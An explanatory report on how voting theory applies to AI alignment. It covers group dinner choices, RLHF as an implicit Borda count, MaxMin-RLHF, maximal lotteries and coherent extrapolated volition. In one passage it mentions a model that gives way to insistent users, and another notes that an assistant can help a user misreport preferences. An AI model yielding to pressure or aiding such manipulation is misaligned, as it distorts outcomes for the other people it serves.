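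A smaller penalty for lying still reduces the incentive to lie. Fickinger and colleagues considered three voters choosing among three options, with ties broken at random and each person's values adding up to 1. If the other two voters split between a voter's second and third choices, an honest vote creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average, while voting for the second choice makes it win. A voter therefore sometimes has a reason to lie if their second choice is worth more than 1/3 to them, which is true of a third of all possible sets of values. The share falls to a ninth when β is 1, which means the voter also has to live with the option they voted for. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in an ordinary vote, because 0.4 is more than 1/3, but not when β is 1, because 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 0.5 + 1/3.

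The weakness of the approach is that people's own work mostly reveals their favourites. None of the five friends would cook pizza for themselves, so the robot would never learn that they all accept it. The researchers suggest that the robot reward each person for a given action only once, so that people move on to their next choices, but their proven guarantee for this method weakens as the number of options grows. They also tested their ideas only in a very simple simulation, where β had to exceed 100 before the strategic person became honest.

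The restaurant concierge that draws on two years of dining history already has some of this protection. Eli is unlikely to eat two years of vegan lunches to win one dinner. (He may, however, have eaten them because the restaurant is next to his office.)

### What exaggeration does to a trained model

An AI system that makes thousands of decisions for many people can't ask them about each one. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose comparing such systems by their effects on people instead of by their internal settings.

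A model might have to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. Patient A would gain four more years of life than B, but B has waited two years longer. If the model picks A with probability 0.9, which is 0.4 above a coin toss, the decision contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 years of life and 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 years of waiting. Averaging these contributions over all the model's decisions gives its *impact*, a list with one number for each feature. In symbols, ψ = E[α(*p* − ½)], where α is the first option's features minus the second's and *p* is the chance of picking the first option.

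A person's benefit is the sum of the impacts on each feature, each multiplied by how much they care about that feature. Someone with weights of 2 for life and 1 for waiting gets 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4. Someone with weights of 1 and 3 gets 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, and would have been better off with a coin toss. The highest-total rule adds the two people's weights and picks A. But if the second person reports four times their true weights, 4 and 12, the sums become 6 and 13, and B wins 26 to 24.

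Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that members can't gain by misstating what they want if the rule uses only which side each person takes on each decision, and if extra support never hurts an option. Majority voting on every decision and random dictatorship both meet these conditions. A member who multiplies all their weights by four still takes the same sides, so the result doesn't change. This allows more rules than Gibbard's 1977 theorem because the model assumes that each person's benefits add up across features and decisions.

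The proof covers only one person acting alone. In the railway carriage, Ana and Ben could agree to vote for smoking in exchange for Chloe's vote for the radio, and all three would prefer the result to what they would get if each voted honestly.

The result also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the researchers' assumptions, pooling everyone's choices has the same effect as picking one of those people at random for each question and following their choice. Nobody gains by lying if the choices show only which answer a person prefers. In practice, people choose more consistently when they care more, and then someone who acts as if they cared more than they do always gains, and gains more the more they exaggerate.

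To see how much total benefit a group loses by ensuring truthfulness, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the benefit from random dictatorship with the highest possible total in four sets of human choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the share of people on the larger side of a decision and the share on the smaller side.

| Choices about | Benefit lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
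| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who gets donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The more people agree, the less the group loses by following one of them at random, a method called random dictatorship. In theory, the group could lose nearly everything if a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly want the opposite, but none of the four datasets looked like that. The method's advantage was that it spread the benefits most evenly when people's choices were consistent.

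These percentages measure only what a group loses by protecting itself against exaggeration. Measuring the benefit would also require knowing how much the highest-total rule loses when people exaggerate, but the researchers treated everyone's choices as sincere. The highest percentage is also the least reliable, because the fitted preferences predicted people's other Moral Machine choices only 60% of the time, not far above guessing. The food data come from just 19 people. All four losses are for random dictatorship, and a majority vote on each decision would probably lose less when people care roughly equally about the outcome.

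### Whoever argues hardest

Friends may rarely lie about what they want. Ana needs to know roughly how the others will rate the dinners before she can pick a useful lie, and the lie can backfire, as Eli's answer showed. Most people would also rather eat a dinner they like less than have their friends catch them lying. None of these papers measured how often friends misreport, but for one dinner it is reasonable to assume the group is honest and use a simple rule.

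An assistant can cause the same problem even when nobody is scheming, because people exaggerate in ordinary speech. If Ben writes that he would "rather starve" than eat pizza again and Eli writes that steak is "not really my thing", an assistant that turns words into ratings may give Ben's pizza a 0 and Eli's steak a 4, when the true ratings are 6 and 1. Ben didn't plan this, but his way of talking has distorted the ratings as much as a lie would. A model that gives way to insistent users makes this worse, and over time the others learn that insisting works.

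Lying also takes less skill than it used to, because Ana can ask her own assistant to fill in the ratings so that she gets steak. The assistant only has to do a few sums.

The simplest safeguard is to collect the ratings privately, as the helper did with refusals, and at the same time. Ana then can't see that Thai leads Steakhouse by four points. The drawback is again that the friends hear less of each other's reasons.

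Asking members for less detail limits how much one person can change the result. With yes-or-no answers, Ana alone can only bring Pizza down to a tie with Thai, but the helper no longer learns how much most of the group prefers Thai. Scoring each dinner by its middle rating has a similar effect. Ana's false 0 for Thai would change nothing, but the group would go to the steakhouse, because its middle rating is 10 despite Dev's 0 and Eli's 1.

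Economists often charge each person for the loss their ratings cause the others, a remedy that Fickinger and colleagues also mention in the earlier paper. Suppose a point is worth a dollar to everyone. Ana's false 0 moves the group from Thai to Steakhouse, and the other four lose 28 − 21 = 7 points. She would pay $7 to gain three points, so she has no reason to lie. But Dev would have to pay too, even though he is honest. Without him the group would choose Steakhouse, and moving to Thai lowers the others' total by 31 − 25 = 6 points. The friends can't share his $6, because that could give them new reasons to misreport. Few groups of friends would accept this arrangement, and a point isn't worth the same number of dollars to a student as to a surgeon.

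If the members don't trust each other, they can vote between two options, or draw a name and let that person choose. But somebody must choose the two options for the vote, and the draw will never pick pizza, because it is nobody's first choice.

An assistant can reduce the advantage of forceful language by turning each person's words into ratings on the same short form and checking them privately with that person before adding them up. Sending five messages about steak then counts for no more than sending one. This process is slower and can miss reasons that a number can't express, so the assistant should still ask whether anyone has one. If Eli answers that he is allergic to something in every Thai dish, the assistant should take Thai off the list instead of lowering his rating of 4.

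## From a small group to one model that serves millions

The friends' assistant has to settle one dinner for five people, but the company that trained it must decide how it will treat millions of people who disagree about how blunt it should be, how it should talk about abortion and what it should refuse to do.

### Five friends, five recipes

Often the company doesn't need a single answer. If each friend asks for a recipe to cook at home, Ana can get steak and Eli can get lentils. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that a group choosing a restaurant can split up when it disagrees badly. They suggest that developers might likewise build several AI systems, one for each existing group, such as a country, or one for each set of people who give similar feedback.

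One model can also vary its answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that estimate a user's tastes from a handful of choices. These methods assume that tastes differ mostly along a few dimensions, perhaps length and formality, so a few choices are enough to estimate where Eli falls. For a contested question, the model can lay out several views. Conitzer and colleagues propose voting rules that pick a small set of answers that together reflect what people want, and the model could present these as a list. A list suits "Should the voting age be 16?" much better than "Is the cinema open tonight?", where it would put a false answer next to the true one.

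Some choices still have to be the same for everyone. Suppose Eli wants the model to refuse to help anyone stalk another person. Refusing only Eli's own requests wouldn't give him what he wants. The model also needs default behaviour for people it knows nothing about, and somebody has to decide which views belong on a list. Some actions also affect everyone at once. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, imagines a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can speak differently to each of them, but they all have to share one living room temperature.

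Personalisation has drawbacks even where it is possible. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may conflict when they interact. Personalisation also requires the developer to collect information about each user. For a recipe these drawbacks are small, and the developer has little reason to make Ana and Eli agree.

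### The vote inside the training

For the choices that remain, developers commonly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's choices between pairs of answers that came up in the last section. It works roughly like this:

1. **Comparisons.** A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person called a rater picks one. Many raters do this for many questions.
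2. **Rewards.** The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer *y* a number *r*(*y*). Most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers *y* to *z* is e^*r*(*y*) / (e^*r*(*y*) + e^*r*(*z*)). Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance, and an answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance.
3. **Fitting.** The developer adjusts the rewards until these chances match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.
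4. **Training.** The developer trains the original model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before.

The third step is an ordinary statistical estimate if the raters all want the same thing and differ only because they make mistakes. But if they want different things, the same calculation combines their wishes, so it applies an aggregation rule even if the developer never chose one.

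Halpern and colleagues identify the rule in an ideal case, where the reward model can give each answer any number. If raters have also compared every pair of answers equally often, the rewards rank the answers by how many comparisons they won. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If Thai food had won more often than its reward implies, a higher reward would fit the choices better. All the answers face the same opponents, so an answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual ones.

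Counting wins gives the same totals as the Borda count, in which a friend's first choice gets three points. The table shows what happens if the five friends act as raters and compare each pair of dinners once. The last two columns assume that the model originally suggested each dinner 25% of the time. Training multiplies each share by e^(*βr*), where *β* is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

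| Dinner | Wins (of 15) | Learned reward | Suggested after training, *β* = 1 | Suggested after training, *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 10 | 0.55 | 39% | 90% |
| Steakhouse | 9 | 0.33 | 31% | 10% |
| Pizza | 7 | −0.10 | 20% | under 1% |
| Vegan | 4 | −0.77 | 10% | under 1% |

The model learns to suggest Thai, although three of the five friends prefer Steakhouse. The rewards imply that 55% of the friends prefer Thai to Steakhouse, when only 40% do. This happens because the reward model gives each dinner a single number, and Thai's number also has to fit its 4-to-1 wins over Pizza and Vegan.

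This result isn't obviously bad, since Thai also has the highest total rating. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people rank fairly high over options that some love and others hate, and Halpern and colleagues report the usual complaint that this rewards bland answers. The last column is more worrying, because a lead of one win in 15 has become a lead of 90% to 10%. A user who asks for a suggestion would hardly ever hear about the vegan restaurant. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing *preference collapse*.

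A small change in how the developer cleans the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' individual choices about a pair with the majority's choice before training. The rewards then rank the options by how many majority contests each one wins, a method called the Copeland rule. Steakhouse wins three contests, Thai two, Pizza one and Vegan none, so the same five friends now get a model that suggests the steakhouse.

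### A second steakhouse and a hot curry

The Borda count has a weakness that matters more for chatbots than for restaurants. Suppose someone adds a second steakhouse to the list, and every friend ranks it just below the first. With five dinners, a first place is worth four points, and the totals become Steakhouse 14, Thai 12, Pizza 9, the second steakhouse 9 and Vegan 6. Steakhouse now beats Thai, although nobody has changed their mind.

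A language model can easily write the same answer in ten different ways. If the developer's sample happens to contain many versions of one answer, the number of versions can affect the rewards as if it reflected what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then share the weight that one of them would have had alone, though the developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

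A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it bases each score on features the answer shares with others. This means it can't set each score independently, and it can even rank answers against a group's unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model's only input is how spicy a curry is, and all five friends like medium best, then hot, then mild. Most of their comparisons favor the spicier curry, so the best fit gives more reward for more spice and ranks hot above medium. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such failures can occur for a wide range of fitting methods when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They also report that later work extended the result to more flexible models. A large reward model can use far more information than spiciness, and the proof doesn't show how often it makes this mistake.

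Like rankings, comparisons leave out how much people care. Some of this can be recovered if raters are a little inconsistent, because someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, and how often they do so depends on how strong their preference is.

Halpern and colleagues bound how much satisfaction this can lose. They assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and they use a number *η* to measure how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. They then compare the best possible average satisfaction with what the Borda winner provides. For large *η*, the worst-case ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to *η* and at most in proportion to *η*². No rule that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio much below *η*/2. If *η* is 20, a rater whose satisfaction with two answers differs by 0.1 picks the one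 they prefer about 88% of the time, and even the best rule could in principle lose roughly nine tenths of the achievable satisfaction.

These are worst cases, and losses seem to be much smaller in real groups. In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, even following one randomly chosen person lost only 16% to 42%. The bounds are more useful as a guide to what to ask raters. With a single comparison from each rater, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between people who love an answer and people who hate it. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under fairly mild assumptions, and the developer could then apply almost any rule.

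### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who wants to protect minorities can apply the least-misery rule from the dinner example to training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the smaller a group is, and the more its preferences differ from others', the further a single reward must be from the one that would suit that group. Their method therefore learns several reward models. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains the rater's choices, refits each reward model to its raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time raising the reward of whichever group is then worst off.

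They tested this by having GPT-2, a very old and small model, write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a good result, but the two groups' wishes didn't conflict, because a review can easily be both. The new method produced an option that everyone could accept, which training on a single reward had failed to do.

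A larger test used Tulu2-7B, also an old model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. On one of three datasets, the language model trained on such lopsided data beat the original model 56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were 58% and 56%, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe using equal groups of raters for it. A single reward model trained on equal groups scored 56% and 53%, so the fairer comparison shows a gain of only two or three points, on 50 test questions.

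The method protects groups, so the result can depend on how many groups the developer looks for. Suppose the developer sorts the five friends into two groups, with Ana, Ben and Chloe in one and Dev and Eli in the other, and uses each group's average rating.

| Dinner | Ana, Ben and Chloe | Dev and Eli | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thai | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pizza | 6 | 6 | 6 |
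| Vegan | 2.3 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Thai wins because Eli's 4 is averaged with Dev's 10. With three groups, one of which contains only Eli, the lowest group average for Thai drops to 4 and Pizza wins. Among millions of people, averaging will always hide someone's objection.

To apply the least-misery rule, the developer also needs to know whether one group is less satisfied than another, and comparisons don't provide this. Adding five points to every reward in Dev and Eli's reward model would change none of its predictions, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to fix a starting point for each group, for instance by setting the reward of the original model's answers to zero. Like the choice of fallback in a negotiation, this choice can favour one side.

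### A lottery that no other lottery beats

Others want training to follow the majority more faithfully. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 points under the Borda count, blue 6 and green 2, so training on rewards favours red, although a majority likes blue best. They find this counterintuitive and propose a rule called a maximal lottery.

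The *margin* of one option over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. We can compare two lotteries by repeatedly drawing an option from each and averaging the margins. A *maximal lottery* is one whose average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. If there is a majority winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty.

The rule becomes more interesting when there is no majority winner. In the earlier example, the film beats bowling, bowling beats karaoke and karaoke beats the film, each by 2 to 1, so every margin is 1/3. Let *f*, *b* and *k* be the chances of the film, bowling and karaoke. A maximal lottery has to hold its own against each activity:

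- against the film, (*k* − *b*)/3 ≥ 0
- against bowling, (*f* − *k*)/3 ≥ 0
- against karaoke, (*b* − *f*)/3 ≥ 0

So *k* is at least *b*, *f* is at least *k* and *b* is at least *f*, which is possible only if all three chances are 1/3. If the margins differ, each activity's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the film beats bowling by 60% to 40%, bowling beats karaoke by 70% to 30% and karaoke beats the film by 55% to 45%. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so the chances are 4/7 for the film, 1/7 for bowling and 2/7 for karaoke.

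Nobody can write out such inequalities for every answer a language model might give. *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates the solution by having a model compete against versions of itself. Each writes an answer, a third model estimates which answer people would prefer, and training makes the first model do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. The trained model *π* maximizes the minimum of *P*(*π* ≻ *π*′) over all rivals *π*′, where *P*(*π* ≻ *π*′) is the chance that a random person prefers its answer to the rival's. The method doesn't reduce people's choices to one reward per answer, and according to Halpern and colleagues it achieves the best possible guarantee of about *η*/2.

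Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried both kinds of training on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They asked it for a favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons by people with the preferences above. Ordinary training made it answer red almost every time, and the lottery method made it answer blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the answer under ordinary training changed from red to blue, while the answer under the lottery method remained blue. When the preferences formed a circle, ordinary training arbitrarily produced green, and the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time.

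The experiment confirms the theory in a case with three one-word answers and invented people. It can't show whether the majority *should* get blue when red is first or second on everybody's list and two of the five like blue least. The friends are in nearly the same position. Their maximal lottery picks the steakhouse with certainty, although Dev and Eli refuse to eat there, whereas the Borda count picks the Thai restaurant. A developer who switches to the new method to respect people's preferences better would be choosing majority rule, with its usual drawback for people who are always in the minority. The method handles exact copies of an answer well, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change its result.

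### Leaving the pizza toppings alone

A more cautious AI would act only where people agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the best-known proposal of this kind, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He intended it only for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose builders were extremely confident that they could give it a complicated goal. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew what it knows, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would then act to the extent that most people's improved wishes agree. For example, if nearly everyone would want protection from a dangerous machine but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and let them choose their own toppings.

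Arbital also applies the idea to a helper who can bring only one kind of juice for two people. The helper should bring a kind that both like, provided it isn't poisonous. If there is none, the helper should find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who wins. This is close to the order this report recommends for the friends.

Miller, who has studied human nature for 30 years, doubts that an AI could be aligned with people in general when their interests conflict at every level above the individual. A commenter replied that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving somebody dying of cancer. Miller answered that people can't even agree on public funding for research into longer lives, and that some consider death natural and good. But he accepts that most people in most cultures think murder is worse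 than assault, and assault worse than theft.

Much of this dispute is about how specific the question is. Nearly everyone wants a cure for a sick child, but far fewer agree on how much to spend on it. Yudkowsky's defenders can rightly add that today's disagreements are weak evidence of what better-informed people would want. But this makes the proposal very hard to test, since nobody can check the AI's claim about what Miller would think after hearing every argument. Leaving a matter alone isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever likes things as they are, as one person's veto over dinner does.

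The proposal also needs a fallback in case bargaining fails, and here a random draw can be dangerous. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as the best possible future is good. If the fallback is to draw one person to rule, this group has a 1% chance of winning. The expected harm to everyone else is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is as much as the best future is worth, so the group could demand nearly everything in return for giving up that chance. The friends can safely use a draw as their fallback because the worst result is a bad dinner, but a helper serving a whole society would first have to exclude the terrible outcomes from the draw.

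Even with such limits, a large majority might want something monstrous, such as the right to own artificial beings that can suffer. Arbital suggests that the people who built the AI could get a yes-or-no vote on the final result, which would guard against this by giving a veto to a small group that nobody elected. A commenter on the page questions whether equal weight for every living person is the natural starting point. A rich person might ask for weight in proportion to current influence, and someone with many children might ask for votes for future generations.

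### Raters are not voters

All these methods treat a person's choice between two answers as something like a vote. The friends who vote on dinner will eat it themselves, but raters are usually hired through online platforms and make up a tiny share of the people an AI system affects. Conitzer and colleagues would like developers to choose raters more as a city chooses a citizens' assembly, so that they represent everybody affected, or to let people elect them. Raters may also be judging somebody else's needs rather than expressing their own preferences, as when a developer asks which answer is more "helpful". It can then make sense to give experienced raters more weight, which would be unfair in a vote about dinner. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply here.

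The friends also chose to eat together, and any of them can go home. The people a widely used model serves didn't choose to form a group. Users can switch to another model, but a person whose job application a model screens can't. Few citizens chose their country either, but they usually have rights that the winners of a vote can't take away and courts that enforce them. Conitzer and colleagues mention that a dissatisfied group could pool its money and build its own system, though that would be expensive.

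Unlike a ballot, which has a fixed list of options, a question to a chatbot has unlimited possible answers. In practice, the rater sees only two, both written by the model. An answer can't win if the model never writes it, however popular it would be, and it may win just because the model writes many versions of it. A developer can also let raters write the answer they would have liked, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as one way to get beyond a short list.

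People who talk to a model every day may also come to like what it does. If a model always gives cheerful answers and people get used to them, the next round of ratings will seem to confirm that they wanted cheerfulness. Arbital notes the same difficulty in asking a superintelligence what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI's own actions will influence their views. Politicians also try to change voters' minds, but they have opponents who push the other way, and other people usually count the votes.

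Finally, someone who loses an election can try again at the next one. Developers retrain their models, often several times a year, but they decide when to do it and whom to ask. Raters in a minority can't campaign, and training doesn't record who lost last time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest a version of their method that would keep updating as people's preferences change. A developer could go further and use something like perpetual voting, giving more weight to groups whose wishes were not reflected in the previous model. If a superintelligence acted only once on what it had learned, the losing side might not get another chance.

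### Some rule is already in use

Conitzer and colleagues give a good reason for developers to consider voting theory despite these differences. Developers who train a model on comparisons from people who disagree are already combining those people's wishes, in a way that is hard to see and may be flawed, so they would do better to choose the rule deliberately. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, likewise conclude that the goal a developer sets for training can amount to a particular voting rule, often the Borda count, even if the developer meant to take no side.

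Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule visible by having several raters rank the same answers and combining their rankings with a rule the developer has named in advance. The developer then trains the model on the combined ranking instead of one rater's opinion. If the five friends were the raters, the developer would have to write down whether it was using the Borda count, which gives Thai, or majority choice, which gives Steakhouse, and anyone could ask why. This takes more work, because five people have to read what one person reads now. Another version predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each answer. It needs fewer raters but, like the predicted rankings in the Habermas Machine, it doesn't give an accurate vote to people whose wishes are hard to predict.

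The reply is convincing about the rule. Even if the comparison with elections is inexact, a developer who knows that training works roughly like a Borda count can look for near-copies in the data, check how minorities fare, and avoid accidentally switching to another rule when cleaning the labels.

The result doesn't necessarily have the authority of an election. Conitzer and colleagues hope that a more principled process will be fairer, make developers less likely to miss something important and win wider acceptance. The rule alone can't achieve this if the raters are unrepresentative, the model writes the options they choose between and the developer decides when to ask again. Even a principled process may not win acceptance, because once Ana knows that the rule decides between steak and Thai food, she has a reason to argue about the rule.

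Developers also make many choices without any vote. Some train their models on written principles, often called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers behind the first one as saying they assembled it in a "fairly ad-hoc way". For some refusals, deciding without a vote may be better than counting raters' choices, because experts should judge whether a set of instructions would help someone make a weapon. A developer can be open about such a choice by publishing the principle, naming who wrote it and giving people who object a way to have it changed.
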